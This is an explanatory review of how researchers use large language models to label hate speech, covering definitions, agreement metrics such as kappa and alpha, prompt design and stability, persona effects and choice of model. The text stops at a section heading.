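# Using large language models to label hateful content in research: validity, reproducibility and disclosure

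## How language models are used to label hateful content, and how labels are scored

Research on hate speech and content moderation relies on labels, which record whether a post belongs to a category such as "hateful". For most of the field's history, human coders assigned these labels by reading posts one at a time and following a codebook, a written definition of the category with rules for applying it. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) instead, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An LLM that sorts texts from written instructions, usually with no training on the particular task, is called an LLM classifier. It is much faster and far cheaper than a team of coders. Whether its labels are good enough depends first on what the researcher wants to use them for.

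### What researchers want labels for

The simplest use is to measure prevalence, the share of posts in a collection that are hateful. Another is to test whether an event or policy changed that share. For example, Daniel Hickey and colleagues compared posts on X from before and after Elon Musk's purchase of the company. Hateful posts were roughly one and a half times as frequent in the months after the sale as in the months before it, according to Scimex's *After Elon Musk took over, hate speech increased on X (Twitter)* (2025). Such a comparison can be accurate despite some errors that would ruin a prevalence estimate. A method that misses half of all hateful posts still gives the right ratio, provided it misses the same share before and after and wrongly flags few other posts.

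Other researchers need labelled posts to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and LLM labels for that purpose on TikTok hate speech. Some researchers want to audit a platform by checking what its moderators did with posts that an independent party has judged hateful.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, carried out such an audit of Twitter as it was before the sale. They drew samples in eight languages and four countries from all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. Thirty-six native or near-native speakers labelled 540,000 of these tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three coders read each tweet, the majority label was used, and the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one coder had marked as hateful. On average across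 the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day.

Five months later the team queried Twitter again and found about 80% of the hateful tweets still online. With other features of the tweet and its author held constant, a hateful tweet was only 0.2 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than a neutral one, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Scam tweets were 29 points more likely to have disappeared than neutral ones, and tweets with adult content were 17 points more likely.

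These findings rest entirely on 1.6 million human labels, which few research groups could pay for. Tonneau and colleagues also used the labelled tweets to test automated systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as an LLM classifier. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many that the coders had not judged hateful.

### From post to stored label

Suppose a post calls the people of a country cockroaches. The codebook counts comparing a group to vermin as an attack on it, so a human coder would label the post hateful. To get the same judgement from a model, the researcher turns the codebook into a prompt, the text the model receives as input.

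The prompt that Tonneau and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.1 is typical. It first assigns the model the role of an expert in hate speech detection, then defines hate speech and lists common forms such as threats, dehumanisation and slurs. Posts that target no identity group, or are merely offensive, political or profane, count as non-hate. Finally, the prompt instructs the model to return a single number, 1 for hate or 0 for non-hate. A short program adds each post to the end of the prompt and sends it to the model separately, so that no judgement influences another.

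What comes back is a prediction. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain it by way of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, which weighs up a handful of predictors to give a probability. An LLM computes thousands of features from the input and uses them to give a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

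P(next token is tᵢ) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is the list of features computed from the prompt and post, and wᵢ is the list of weights the model learned for token tᵢ. If the prompt works, nearly all the probability falls on "1" and "0". A setting called temperature then controls how the program chooses between them. At zero, it takes the more likely token. At 1.0, the value in the Twitter study, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it may label a borderline post 1 on one run and 0 on the next. Either way, the output is a likely continuation of the text, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, may not be the correct label.

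Finally, a script checks that the output is a 1 or a 0 and stores it with the post's identifier. Models sometimes refuse to handle hateful text or add an unrequested explanation, so the researcher needs a rule for those cases. Careful researchers keep the raw output, the exact prompt, the model version and the date. They also set aside a sample of posts with human reference labels, which they will compare with the model's labels, and keep that sample out of the prompt's examples and any training data.

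Older methods include word lists, trained classifiers and scoring services. A word list flags any post that contains a listed term, which is fast and transparent but ignores context. When Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day of tweets for nine phrases chosen as unambiguous calls to kill or exterminate a group, they got 90 matches, of which 5 were genuine. A trained classifier learns the category from thousands of labelled examples, so it reflects the definition that the coders of those examples used. A scoring service, such as the Perspective API, returns a number for each post, and the researcher chooses the cutoff. Researchers also combine these tools. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, Hickey and colleagues found candidate posts with a dictionary and then ran them through Perspective.

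An LLM classifier needs no training set, and a researcher can change its definition of hateful content by rewriting a paragraph. But if it is set up to output only 1 or 0, it can't rank posts, which is what scores are most useful for. In the Twitter data, no cutoff gave the trained classifiers or Perspective both few false alarms and few misses, yet about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Such scores are a poor basis for automatic removal but work well for deciding what human reviewers should read first.

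### Three constructs that are easy to confuse

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language is insulting or vulgar, whoever it is aimed at. Toxicity is rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The three overlap heavily, and studies that use the terms interchangeably are hard to compare.

Treating offensive or toxic language as hate speech causes errors when a message is one but not the other. A stream of swearing at a referee is offensive and probably toxic, but it doesn't attack a protected group. Hate speech can also contain no swearing. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) examines 227 messages from a white supremacist forum, all of them arguments with at least one premise and a conclusion. Many of their claims sound like plain statements of fact. A measure tuned to rudeness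 could miss such messages and flag the swearing at the referee.

On Twitter, mistaking offensive tweets for hateful ones was the largest single source of false alarms. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best-scoring models ranked as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. Swearing is far more common than hate in ordinary tweets, so if a classifier confuses the two even slightly, much of what it flags will be swearing. Tonneau and colleagues gave their coders a separate "offensive" category for abusive language that targets no protected group. With only two categories, coders would have labelled these tweets "not hateful", and readers could not tell what kind of mistake the classifier was making.

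### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

Construct validity is the degree to which a label captures the concept the researcher claims to measure. Labeling is reliable if a post gets the same label from a second coder or from a second run of the same model. It is reproducible if other people can later obtain the same labels from the original team's materials.

The search for nine violent phrases is perfectly reliable and reproducible, but mostly wrong. Anyone who repeats it on the same tweets will get the same 90 matches, 85 of them incorrect. A commercial LLM, by contrast, may give sound and stable labels for months, but nobody can run the procedure again once the provider replaces the model. The human coders in the Twitter study agreed only moderately with one another. Even so, the majority label of three coders, with a further review of anything that looked hateful, may capture the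 concept better than any one coder's labels.

Readers' most common mistake is to treat agreement as validity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reran yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs and with human coders. The models agreed with the humans more on tasks where the humans agreed more with each other. An agreement score therefore depends on the texts and the coding rule as well as the model. A high score also does not show that the rule was right. If a codebook counts swearing as hate, coders and models may all apply it faithfully, and their labels will measure swearing as well as hate.

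Low reliability limits what researchers can claim. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), an audit of online hate in Singapore, compared eight open models with human judgements on 211 difficult comments. No model's kappa exceeded about 0.42, on a scale (explained below) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study concludes that absolute prevalence is not well defined at that level of agreement. The comments were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the figure does not measure the models' performance on everyday posts, but prevalence estimates depend on how contested posts are labelled.

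### Scoring the labels: an example with 1,000 posts

Take 1,000 posts, of which human coders call 100 hateful. A model flags 80 of those 100, and 90 of the others as well.

| | Humans: hateful | Humans: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: hateful | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model: not hateful | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in the category, treating the human labels as correct. Here it is 80 / 170 = 0.47. Recall is the share of posts in the category that the model flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. This model finds most of the hateful posts, but more than half of the posts it flags are not hateful. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.59.

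Raw agreement, also called accuracy, is the share of posts to which the model and humans give the same label, which here is (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.89. A high score can be misleading when a category is rare, because almost all the agreement is on posts that plainly do not belong to it. In this example, a program that never flagged anything would score 0.90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. The humans call 10% of posts hateful and the model 17%. If each handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "hateful" on 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017 of posts and both would say "not hateful" on 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.747. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.764. In general, for two coders and any number of categories,

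κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σₖ aₖbₖ

where pₒ is raw agreement, pₑ is chance agreement, and aₖ and bₖ are the shares of posts that the first and second coder put in category k. The example gives (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of coder pairs who give a post different labels, averaged over posts (a post with more labels weighs more). Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the labels had landed on posts at random. For unordered categories it is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all labels differ:

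Dₑ = 1 − Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of labels in the pool and nₖ the number in category k. In the example the pool holds 2,000 labels, two for each post, and 270 of them say "hateful". That makes Dₑ 0.234. Dₒ is 0.11, and alpha comes to 0.53, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha is the more flexible measure. It copes with any number of coders, with gaps where a coder skipped a post and, given a different measure of disagreement, with ordered scales. For three or more coders many papers report Fleiss' kappa instead, a relative of Cohen's; the coders in the Twitter study reached 0.50 on it.

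The gap between raw and corrected agreement often appears in real data. *Stronger Together* (2025), an attempt to monitor hate speech in New Zealand, trained a classifier on tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. Its accuracy was 0.89, but its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for each category, was only 0.59. The study interprets this as a sign of poor performance on the rare categories, including hate. Ocampo and colleagues had LLMs sort claims into three categories by whether they deserve a fact-check. On claims from hateful messages, their best model matched the human coder 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35.

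For a researcher estimating prevalence, the share of posts the model flags matters most. In the example, the model flags 170 posts, so a naive count puts prevalence at 17%, while the human figure is 10%. This inflation equals recall divided by precision (0.80 / 0.47 = 1.7). The count is correct only when recall equals precision, which happens when there are as many false alarms as misses.

These scores also change from one collection to another, even when the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the model still catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, but is applied to ordinary Twitter traffic with 0.29% hate. Of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful. The model catches 232 of them and flags 9,971 others. Raw agreement is still 0.90, but precision drops to 0.02 and kappa to 0.04, and measured prevalence is 10.2%, about 35 times the true figure. The rarity of hate probably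 explains much of GPT-5.1's low precision in the Twitter study. The prompt's wording may also contribute, since it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the coders' definition refers to inciting violence and direct attacks.

### How common the practice is, and how often anyone checks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest literature review of LLM labelling in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They searched five databases in March 2025 and kept 93 papers that either test LLMs on social science labelling tasks, including hate speech detection, or give advice on using LLMs for such tasks. Of these, 85 recommend LLM labelling, at least under some conditions, and 8 advise against it. More than 80% of the studies use OpenAI's GPT models, and about three quarters work only with English text.

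Baumann and colleagues report that 48 of the 85 recommending papers (56.5%) disregard validation. This conflicts with the review's own table, which marks validation as present for at least 44 of the 85, leaving at most 41 without it. The counts of papers with and without validation may have been swapped in the text, in which case 37 papers (43.5%) lack it.

It is also unclear what "validation" covers. The review counts 77 of the 93 papers as benchmarking label quality on real datasets, so most of those without validation must have made some such comparison. The table lists Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 paper as lacking validation, even though it tested ChatGPT against crowd workers. The review seems to be criticising these papers for recommending the method without telling readers to check it on their own data. It found only four that warn labelling errors can lead to false statistical conclusions,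 the risk that the rest of the study aims to measure.

None of this shows how many published studies of hate speech rely on LLM labels, since the search covered only tests and advice and dropped papers with fewer than three citations a year. Some recent applied studies do check their LLM labels against human ones. The Singapore audit did so on two separate samples. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), which labels hostile posts across several platforms, scored five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on precision, recall, F1 and kappa against labels that human coders had agreed on among themselves. Because hostile posts are rare, the human-coded sample came from posts that GPT-5 had first sorted into likely positives and negatives. The study therefore uses that sample to judge the models, not to estimate prevalence.

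## Defining the category and writing the instructions

Researchers can judge whether a classifier's labels are correct only after they have defined "hateful". In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how a contested idea becomes a measurement. The researcher starts with a background concept, the range of meanings that people attach to a word, and chooses one specific definition from it. The researcher then writes rules for recognising it in actual cases and applies them to get labels. In an LLM study, the rules appear in both the codebook for human coders and the prompt.

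Halterman and Keith (2024) apply this scheme to language models in *Codebook LLMs*, using protest as their example. One project that counts crowds in the United States treats rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, but CAMEO, a widely used system for coding political events, excludes them. If a researcher asks a model whether a news story describes a protest without defining the term, the answer reflects the mix of usages in the model's training data, which may match neither definition.

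Hate speech has many definitions. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 of them, taken from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, into 14 elements. It treats four as the base of any definition: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and some characteristic of the target. Without that link, the definition describes offensive language. The other elements are optional and include a list of characteristics, a mention of implicit hate, exceptions, and likely consequences.

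Melis and colleagues advise against defining the category with a list of protected groups, because such lists vary with law and culture. They prefer to define it as an attack motivated by inherent characteristics that the speaker attributes to a group. This definition is more faithful to the concept, but it leaves coders to decide whether, say, being a police officer is an inherent characteristic. With a closed list, researchers settle such questions in advance, and readers can see which groups are left out.

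These choices determine construct validity. If a study is meant to track hatred of minorities but its codebook also counts insults to party supporters, the measured trend may rise during election campaigns even if hatred of minorities does not.

### One post, three labels

In one example post, a user claims that women are less intelligent than men. In a second, a user calls a particular party's supporters too stupid to be allowed to comment. In a third, a landlord says he will never rent to people from a certain country and urges other landlords to do the same.

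Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, compare definitions from international bodies and platforms, and note that legal treatments tend to centre on incitement, especially to violence or crime. TikTok's policy, in their comparison, covers attacks based on protected attributes such as race, religion or gender, including claims that a group is mentally inferior and content that furthers its exclusion. For a research definition, take the German codebook of Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, in *Improving Hate Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, which covers language that attacks or devalues people for any characteristic, political views included. Read literally, the three rules give these labels:

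| Post | Law limited to inciting violence | TikTok's policy | German research codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are less intelligent | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| A party's supporters are stupid | Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Do not rent to this nationality | Not hateful | Hateful | Unclear |

The landlord's post is unclear under the research codebook because he insults nobody, and a coder has to decide whether refusing to rent to people "devalues" them. The legal column depends on which law is chosen. The Council of Europe's wording also covers promoting discrimination, so the post would probably count under it. Three careful teams could therefore report quite different amounts of hate in the same collection without any coding errors.

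### Cases the codebook has to settle

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves, in friendship or defiance. Girón and colleagues observe that moderators often treat a slur as enough to label a post hateful, whatever the context. Under that rule, every reclaimed slur is labelled hateful. Exempting use within the group is fairer but hard to apply, because it depends on who wrote the post and the model usually receives only the text. A workable compromise is to exempt a slur when the post itself shows the author applying it to themselves or to friends without hostility. With a separate "cannot tell" code, researchers can also count how often the text wasn't enough to decide.

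Counterspeech, which argues against hate, often repeats hateful words, and so do news reports. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, read 260 posts to which eight models all gave the same wrong label. A quarter of them were quotations or news-style reports. Another 28% involved tone, offensive language or stereotypes, such as a post that harshly criticised Israel's actions without using an antisemitic trope. The models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" and a baseball player's name because both resembled a slur. A codebook can tell coders to judge the author's own stance when a post contains a quotation, but it also needs a rule for authors who pass on a hateful statement without comment.

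Implicit hate relies on irony, stereotypes or coded language. A definition that excludes it misses material like the calmly worded arguments from the white supremacist forum described earlier, but including it too loosely can cause false alarms, as the GPT-5.1 prompt in the Twitter study may have done. Researchers can require coders to write one sentence stating the hostile claim about the group that the post implies, and not count the post as implicit hate if they can't.

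Much of what makes a post hateful may lie outside its text. "They should all go back" could refer to migrants or to a shipment of faulty phones. In the tweets that Patel and colleagues used, the original human coders could open attached images, links and replies, while the models read only the text. Some of the models' explanations for the posts they missed included requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that it was needed. Comparing the models' labels with the coders' therefore partly measures the difference in what each could see, which researchers can remove by giving both the same material.

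### What a published prompt fixes and leaves open

Umansky and colleagues published their whole prompt, which few studies do, so readers can check what it specifies. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same instructions as their human coders for labelling comments on online articles. The prompt defines hate speech based on the United Nations' usage and separately describes toxic speech as insults, threats or vulgarity that don't target anyone's characteristics. The model also had to identify which group a comment attacks and answer in a fixed format. The team named the exact model version and set the temperature at 0.2. Labels from three runs agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 for hate speech and 0.855 for toxic speech.

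Other points remain open, partly because the published English translation differs from the German text that the model received. A researcher who reused the translation would therefore be measuring something different. The English version lists traits such as gender, religion and nationality, then adds that a broader definition "can also" include social status and political views, but it doesn't specify which definition applies. The German version includes any characteristic from the start and gives political views and appearance among its examples. For the main answer, "True" means that a comment contains hate speech in the English version, but hate speech or toxic speech in the German.

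Neither version has a rule for quotation, counterspeech or reclaimed slurs. The prompt calls for the target group, but the sample output has no separate field for it. Even the team's experts needed discussion to apply the definition. Of 69 comments that at least one expert had first labelled hate speech, the final label was hate speech for 47, toxic speech for 8 and neither for 14. These 69 were presumably the disputed comments, since 144 comments have a final label of hate speech.

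The team then tried two other prompts on the same 494 comments. One added a short UN definition to the original instructions. The other, which they had written for fine-tuning (further training of the model on labelled examples), replaced the two-stage questions with a single choice between hate speech, toxic speech and neither. The counts below are sums of the study's three-way results.

| Source of labels | Hate speech | Toxic speech | Neither |
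|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, after discussion | 144 | 94 | 256 |
| Human coders' instructions | 233 | 99 | 162 |
| Short UN definition | 236 | 6 | 252 |
| Single three-way choice | 113 | 261 | 120 |

Umansky and colleagues conclude that the definition only modestly affects how well the model matches the experts. However, it has a large effect on prevalence estimates. The model labels 23% to 48% of the comments as hate speech, depending on the prompt, compared with 29% for the experts. The short UN definition almost eliminates the toxic speech category, while the single-choice prompt nearly triples it. The single-choice prompt changed both the questions and the definition, so it is unclear which of the two affected the labels.

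The study's recall figure of 0.395 for the three-way prompt, in a test that groups hate and toxic speech together, needs correcting. The counts show that, for this prompt alone, the calculation treated the model's "toxic" labels as harmless but the experts' "toxic" labels as harmful. Counting hate and toxic labels as harmful for both the model and the experts gives a recall of 0.97, the highest of any prompt, and a precision of 0.61.

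### Does the model follow the definition?

Halterman and Keith give two reasons why a model's labels can revert to the background concept. The researcher may have supplied only a category name or a brief description, or the model may rely on the meaning it learned in training even when the prompt contains the full codebook. They tested for the second problem with codebooks on American protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos, using four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models had trouble following the codebooks from instructions alone, and further training on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55%. The models date from 2024, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to exceed these results. The problem is still worth testing for, because a hate label alone does not show whether the model followed the codebook.

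Patel and colleagues had eight open-weight models label 11,315 English-language tweets for antisemitism, first with no definition, then with the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition, and then with that definition and its official examples. The tweets also have human labels based on the IHRA definition, under which about 17% are antisemitic. Many governments have adopted this definition, but critics dispute it, mainly over its examples about Israel.

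Adding the IHRA definition of antisemitism to the prompt left most models' F1 for antisemitic posts unchanged or slightly lower. Only QwQ 32B improved, by 0.03. Adding the examples helped most models but made two worse. The definition probably had little effect because the models had already learned it. When asked to define antisemitism, five of the eight referred to the IHRA unprompted. Researchers who write their own definition can't assume that models have learned it, so their prompt has to explain more.

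Telling a model how to read a post can, it seems, help more than giving it an abstract standard. Patel and colleagues wrote a prompt with guided steps, which told the model to look for sarcasm, criticism, quotation and news reporting, to decide whether the post's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to judge the author's stance towards Jews. The prompt improved every model's performance. With 30 runs per post and a majority vote, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66, 0.09 above its score with the definition and examples. They then removed the steps one at a time. Removing the instruction to check the post against the IHRA definition seemed to help most models, while removing the questions about sarcasm, purpose or stance made performance worse.

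Melis and colleagues built their definitions from interchangeable phrases, so two prompts differed only in the elements they contained. They tested these definitions with three small models on 3,901 posts from each of three datasets. Fuller definitions reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others, and helped most on subtle categories such as implicit hate. No pattern held across all models and datasets, so a definition's success with one model is weak evidence that it will work with another.

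Girón and colleagues went further by giving the model a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions instead of asking whether a post was hate speech. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, whether it dehumanises that group, and whether the author endorses the hostility or is quoting it. The model answers each question in a separate call. A decision tree, which is a series of if-then rules learned from human-labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a label.

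They compared this with a direct question on eight models and five datasets, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The checklist did better in 37 of the 40 comparisons. For Mistral 24B, for example, AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. But the checklist prompts also contained explanations and worked examples, and the tree had learned from human labels on other datasets, while the direct question had none of these. The result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the questions themselves contributed.

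The tree learns which answers matter from the labels of earlier datasets, so its classifications depend on the definitions behind those labels. Girón and colleagues chose this deliberately, to adapt to different labelling standards, but it is a drawback for researchers who have their own definition. They could instead write the rule by hand, for instance by requiring a protected target, hostile content and the author's endorsement. Readers could then see the definition in a single line of code.

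Researchers can easily test whether a model follows a codebook by replacing the words "hate speech" with "category A", keeping the definition, and labelling the same posts again. If many labels change, the model was relying on the familiar name. Researchers can also change one rule, for instance by adding political views to the protected characteristics, and check whether the labels change for posts insulting party supporters but not for the others.

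### When only the wording changes

Some labels should change when the definition changes, but not when the prompt says "evaluate" instead of "rate". *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) offers a two-part method for measuring such unwanted changes, modelled on the tests that researchers have long applied to human coders.

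The within-prompt score shows whether a model agrees with itself. The researcher takes a sample of texts (Barrie and colleagues used up to 500), labels them repeatedly with the same prompt, up to 30 times, and computes Krippendorff's alpha as if each run were a different coder:

within-prompt score = α(run 1, run 2, …, run 30)

The between-prompt score does the same across paraphrases. A separate program rewrites the instructions while the part that specifies the answer format stays fixed, since otherwise a change of format could look like a change of judgement. The rewriting program has its own temperature, and raising it makes the paraphrases stray further from the original. At each of 25 settings, from 0.1 to 5.0, it produced ten versions. The model labelled the sample with all ten, three times over, and alpha then treated each version as a coder:

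between-prompt score at setting t = α(version 1, …, version 10)

Resampling the labelled texts 1,000 times gives a margin of error for the score. The researcher plots the score against the setting to see where it falls. A low score is a warning if the paraphrases still carry the original meaning, but a sharp drop at high settings means little because the paraphrases may be garbled. Barrie and colleagues set no pass mark, but suggest looking for the cause whenever a score is below 0.8.

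The method was tested with GPT-3.5 on twelve outcomes in political texts, news and survey data. Most within-prompt scores were above 0.8. Between prompts, several outcomes lost stability even at low settings, mainly where the category was vague or the text contained too little information to choose a label. The full test used about 3.1 million labels and cost $158. A 2% sample, costing about $3, showed the same basic trends for most datasets.

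None of the twelve outcomes was hate speech, which is rare. At the prevalence found in the Twitter study, only one or two of 500 ordinary tweets would be hateful, so alpha would depend on a handful of doubtful cases. The sample therefore needs extra borderline posts. With a long codebook, the paraphraser may also drop a phrase such as "because of their religion", which would change the rule. The package lets researchers edit the paraphrases by hand, and Barrie and colleagues ask them to disclose any edits.

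High stability is weaker evidence of a valid construct than the paper suggests because, as it acknowledges elsewhere, a stable model may be consistently wrong. Low stability is more informative because it reveals a problem before anyone has paid for human labels.

People are also sensitive to wording. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave human coders and five open-weight models the same altered instructions. One task, rating how offensive a comment is, is related to hate labelling. Ten people answered for each combination of text and instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered 100 times each. Li and colleagues measured how far each change shifted the distribution of answers, with 0 meaning no shift.

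Averaged over this task and one on emotions, the distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Much of the human figure is probably noise, since ten answers describe a distribution far less precisely than a hundred. It is more informative that the distance varied much less from one change to another for people (a standard deviation of 0.03) than for models (0.14). Swapping a conjunction barely affected the models' answers, but changing the set of labels affected them a lot.

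Statistical tests showed that some changes affected people's offensiveness ratings: a finer scale, labels of different intensity, added definitions, a request to state confidence, and the same labels in reverse order. According to the paper's summary, reversing the order affected people less than models. That can be true, since reversal shifted the models' ratings by 0.18 to 0.48, but it still affected people. The tests also treat each person's roughly 20 ratings as independent, so the weaker results are uncertain. People and models gave more similar answers when they had the same instructions, which is a good reason to word them identically for both.

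Better wording can also improve a score without improving judgement. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, 2026) used software to rewrite a prompt for labelling toxic comments until a small model scored higher. Most of the gain disappeared when they stopped penalising the model for listing its labels in the wrong order. Wording may matter less for a study's final conclusions than these experiments suggest. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choice explains under 1% of the variance in wrong conclusions.

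### Personas and other cues

The Twitter study's prompt cast the model as an expert. Some researchers go further and assign the model a persona, a described person whose viewpoint it should adopt, often hoping to imitate a range of human coders.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 invented people, then used the personas with the most extreme positions to judge hateful statements and memes. Personas of different leanings differed in how readily they called content harmful. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that the persona was harmless. Personas agreed more with their own political side than with the other, especially in the larger models. On a task about political targets, they tended to defend their own side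 and play down harm to opponents. A researcher comparing abuse of left-wing and right-wing politicians could mistake this bias for a real difference in abuse.

Personality descriptions can have cruder effects. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, gave four small models the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, a popular typology that many psychologists consider unreliable. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching between two types that differ in a single letter changed the answer for 63% of some 20,000 tweets. Under one of the two, the model favoured "yes, hate speech" for every tweet, even though the personality description had no bearing on the definition of hate speech. All the tweets were either hateful or merely offensive, so the test covered only the hardest distinction. For other pairs of types, the answers differed on as few as 8% of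 tweets.

In a survey of 293 people, Yuan and colleagues found that human labels also varied with personality type. "Feeling" types tended to call more posts hateful, whereas the models were more confident in the hate label when given "thinking" and "judging" descriptions, so such personas are a poor substitute for recruiting varied coders.

Seemingly harmless background information can have the same effect. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Hate Personified* that labels from two older models, GPT-3.5 and FlanT5, changed when the prompt mentioned what percentage of people had called a post hateful. Naming the country where someone made the statement also changed the labels, and brought FlanT5's closer to those of coders from that country. Country information may therefore belong in a prompt if the coders have it too, but other people's verdicts do not, because the labels would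 then partly record them.

### From draft to frozen prompt

These results suggest an order of work.

1. **Draft.** Write one text for coders and model. Halterman and Keith's format is a good template: the label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what counts and what doesn't, and an example of each with the reason. Go through the elements that Melis and colleagues identified and record a decision on every one, including those left out. Leave out personas unless the research question requires them.

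2. **Pilot.** Have at least two people and the model label the same small set of posts independently. Choose posts that include slurs, quotations, irony and political insults, since a random sample of ordinary posts will contain hardly any.

3. **Inspect the disagreements.** Read each one and find its cause. The codebook may lack a rule or have an ambiguous one, a coder may have slipped, the model may have ignored a clear instruction, or the post may make no sense without its thread. Only a missing or ambiguous rule calls for new wording. If the model ignores clear rules, try guided questions or another model.

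4. **Revise.** Change the codebook and the prompt together, and write general rules instead of patches for single posts. The gains can be large: in a study by Nakamura and colleagues, a revised codebook raised agreement between human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Check prompt stability at this point, before paying for a large human-coded sample.

5. **Freeze.** Save the exact text in the language the model will receive, along with the date and the versions rejected. Do this before looking at the result the study is about, or the choice of wording can drift towards the prompt that gives the more interesting answer.

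6. **Test on new posts.** After several revisions, the prompt fits the pilot posts, including their accidents, so agreement on them will look too good. Measure it on posts that nobody consulted while revising. If the test leads to another change in the wording, those posts have become pilot material, and the next version needs a fresh set.

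## Choosing the model and its settings

Even with a fixed prompt, two models can flag quite different posts, and so can one model under different settings. Researchers therefore need to choose the model and its settings before the final test on new posts, by comparing candidates on a separate human-coded sample.

### Where the labels can come from

Most studies use a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, through an API, which lets a program submit text and collect the answer. Researchers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines. Moderation endpoints, such as those of OpenAI and Mistral, score text for categories the provider has defined. The older approach is to use a small trained classifier, such as DistilBERT.

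| | Accuracy | Main cost | Privacy of posts | Control over version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model through an API | Often the best without training | A charge per post | Posts go to the provider | Provider can change or retire it |
| Open-weight model run locally | Varies widely between models | Hardware and staff time | Posts stay in-house | Researcher keeps the file |
| Moderation endpoint | Depends on how well the provider's category fits | Usually small | Posts go to the provider | Provider can change or retire it |
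| Small trained classifier | Good on posts like its training data, often poor elsewhere | Human labels | Posts stay in-house | Researcher keeps the file |

An open-weight model protects privacy only if the researchers run it themselves. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used a commercial host instead. This is convenient and does no harm with public test data, but it sends every post to another company. Privacy can matter even for posts that were once public, because users may have since deleted them and hateful posts often mention a named person's religion or sexuality.

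API prices can differ almost tenfold between models. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, paid $0.12 per 1,000 short test sentences for GPT-5.6 Luna and $1.18 for GPT-6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model. At those rates, labelling all 375 million tweets from the day covered by the Twitter study would cost about $45,000 with Luna and $440,000 with Sol. A long codebook would raise both figures. Fang and colleagues also count the time researchers spend learning the tools and testing prompts, and note that human coding can still be cheaper for a small project.

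### How accurate recent models are

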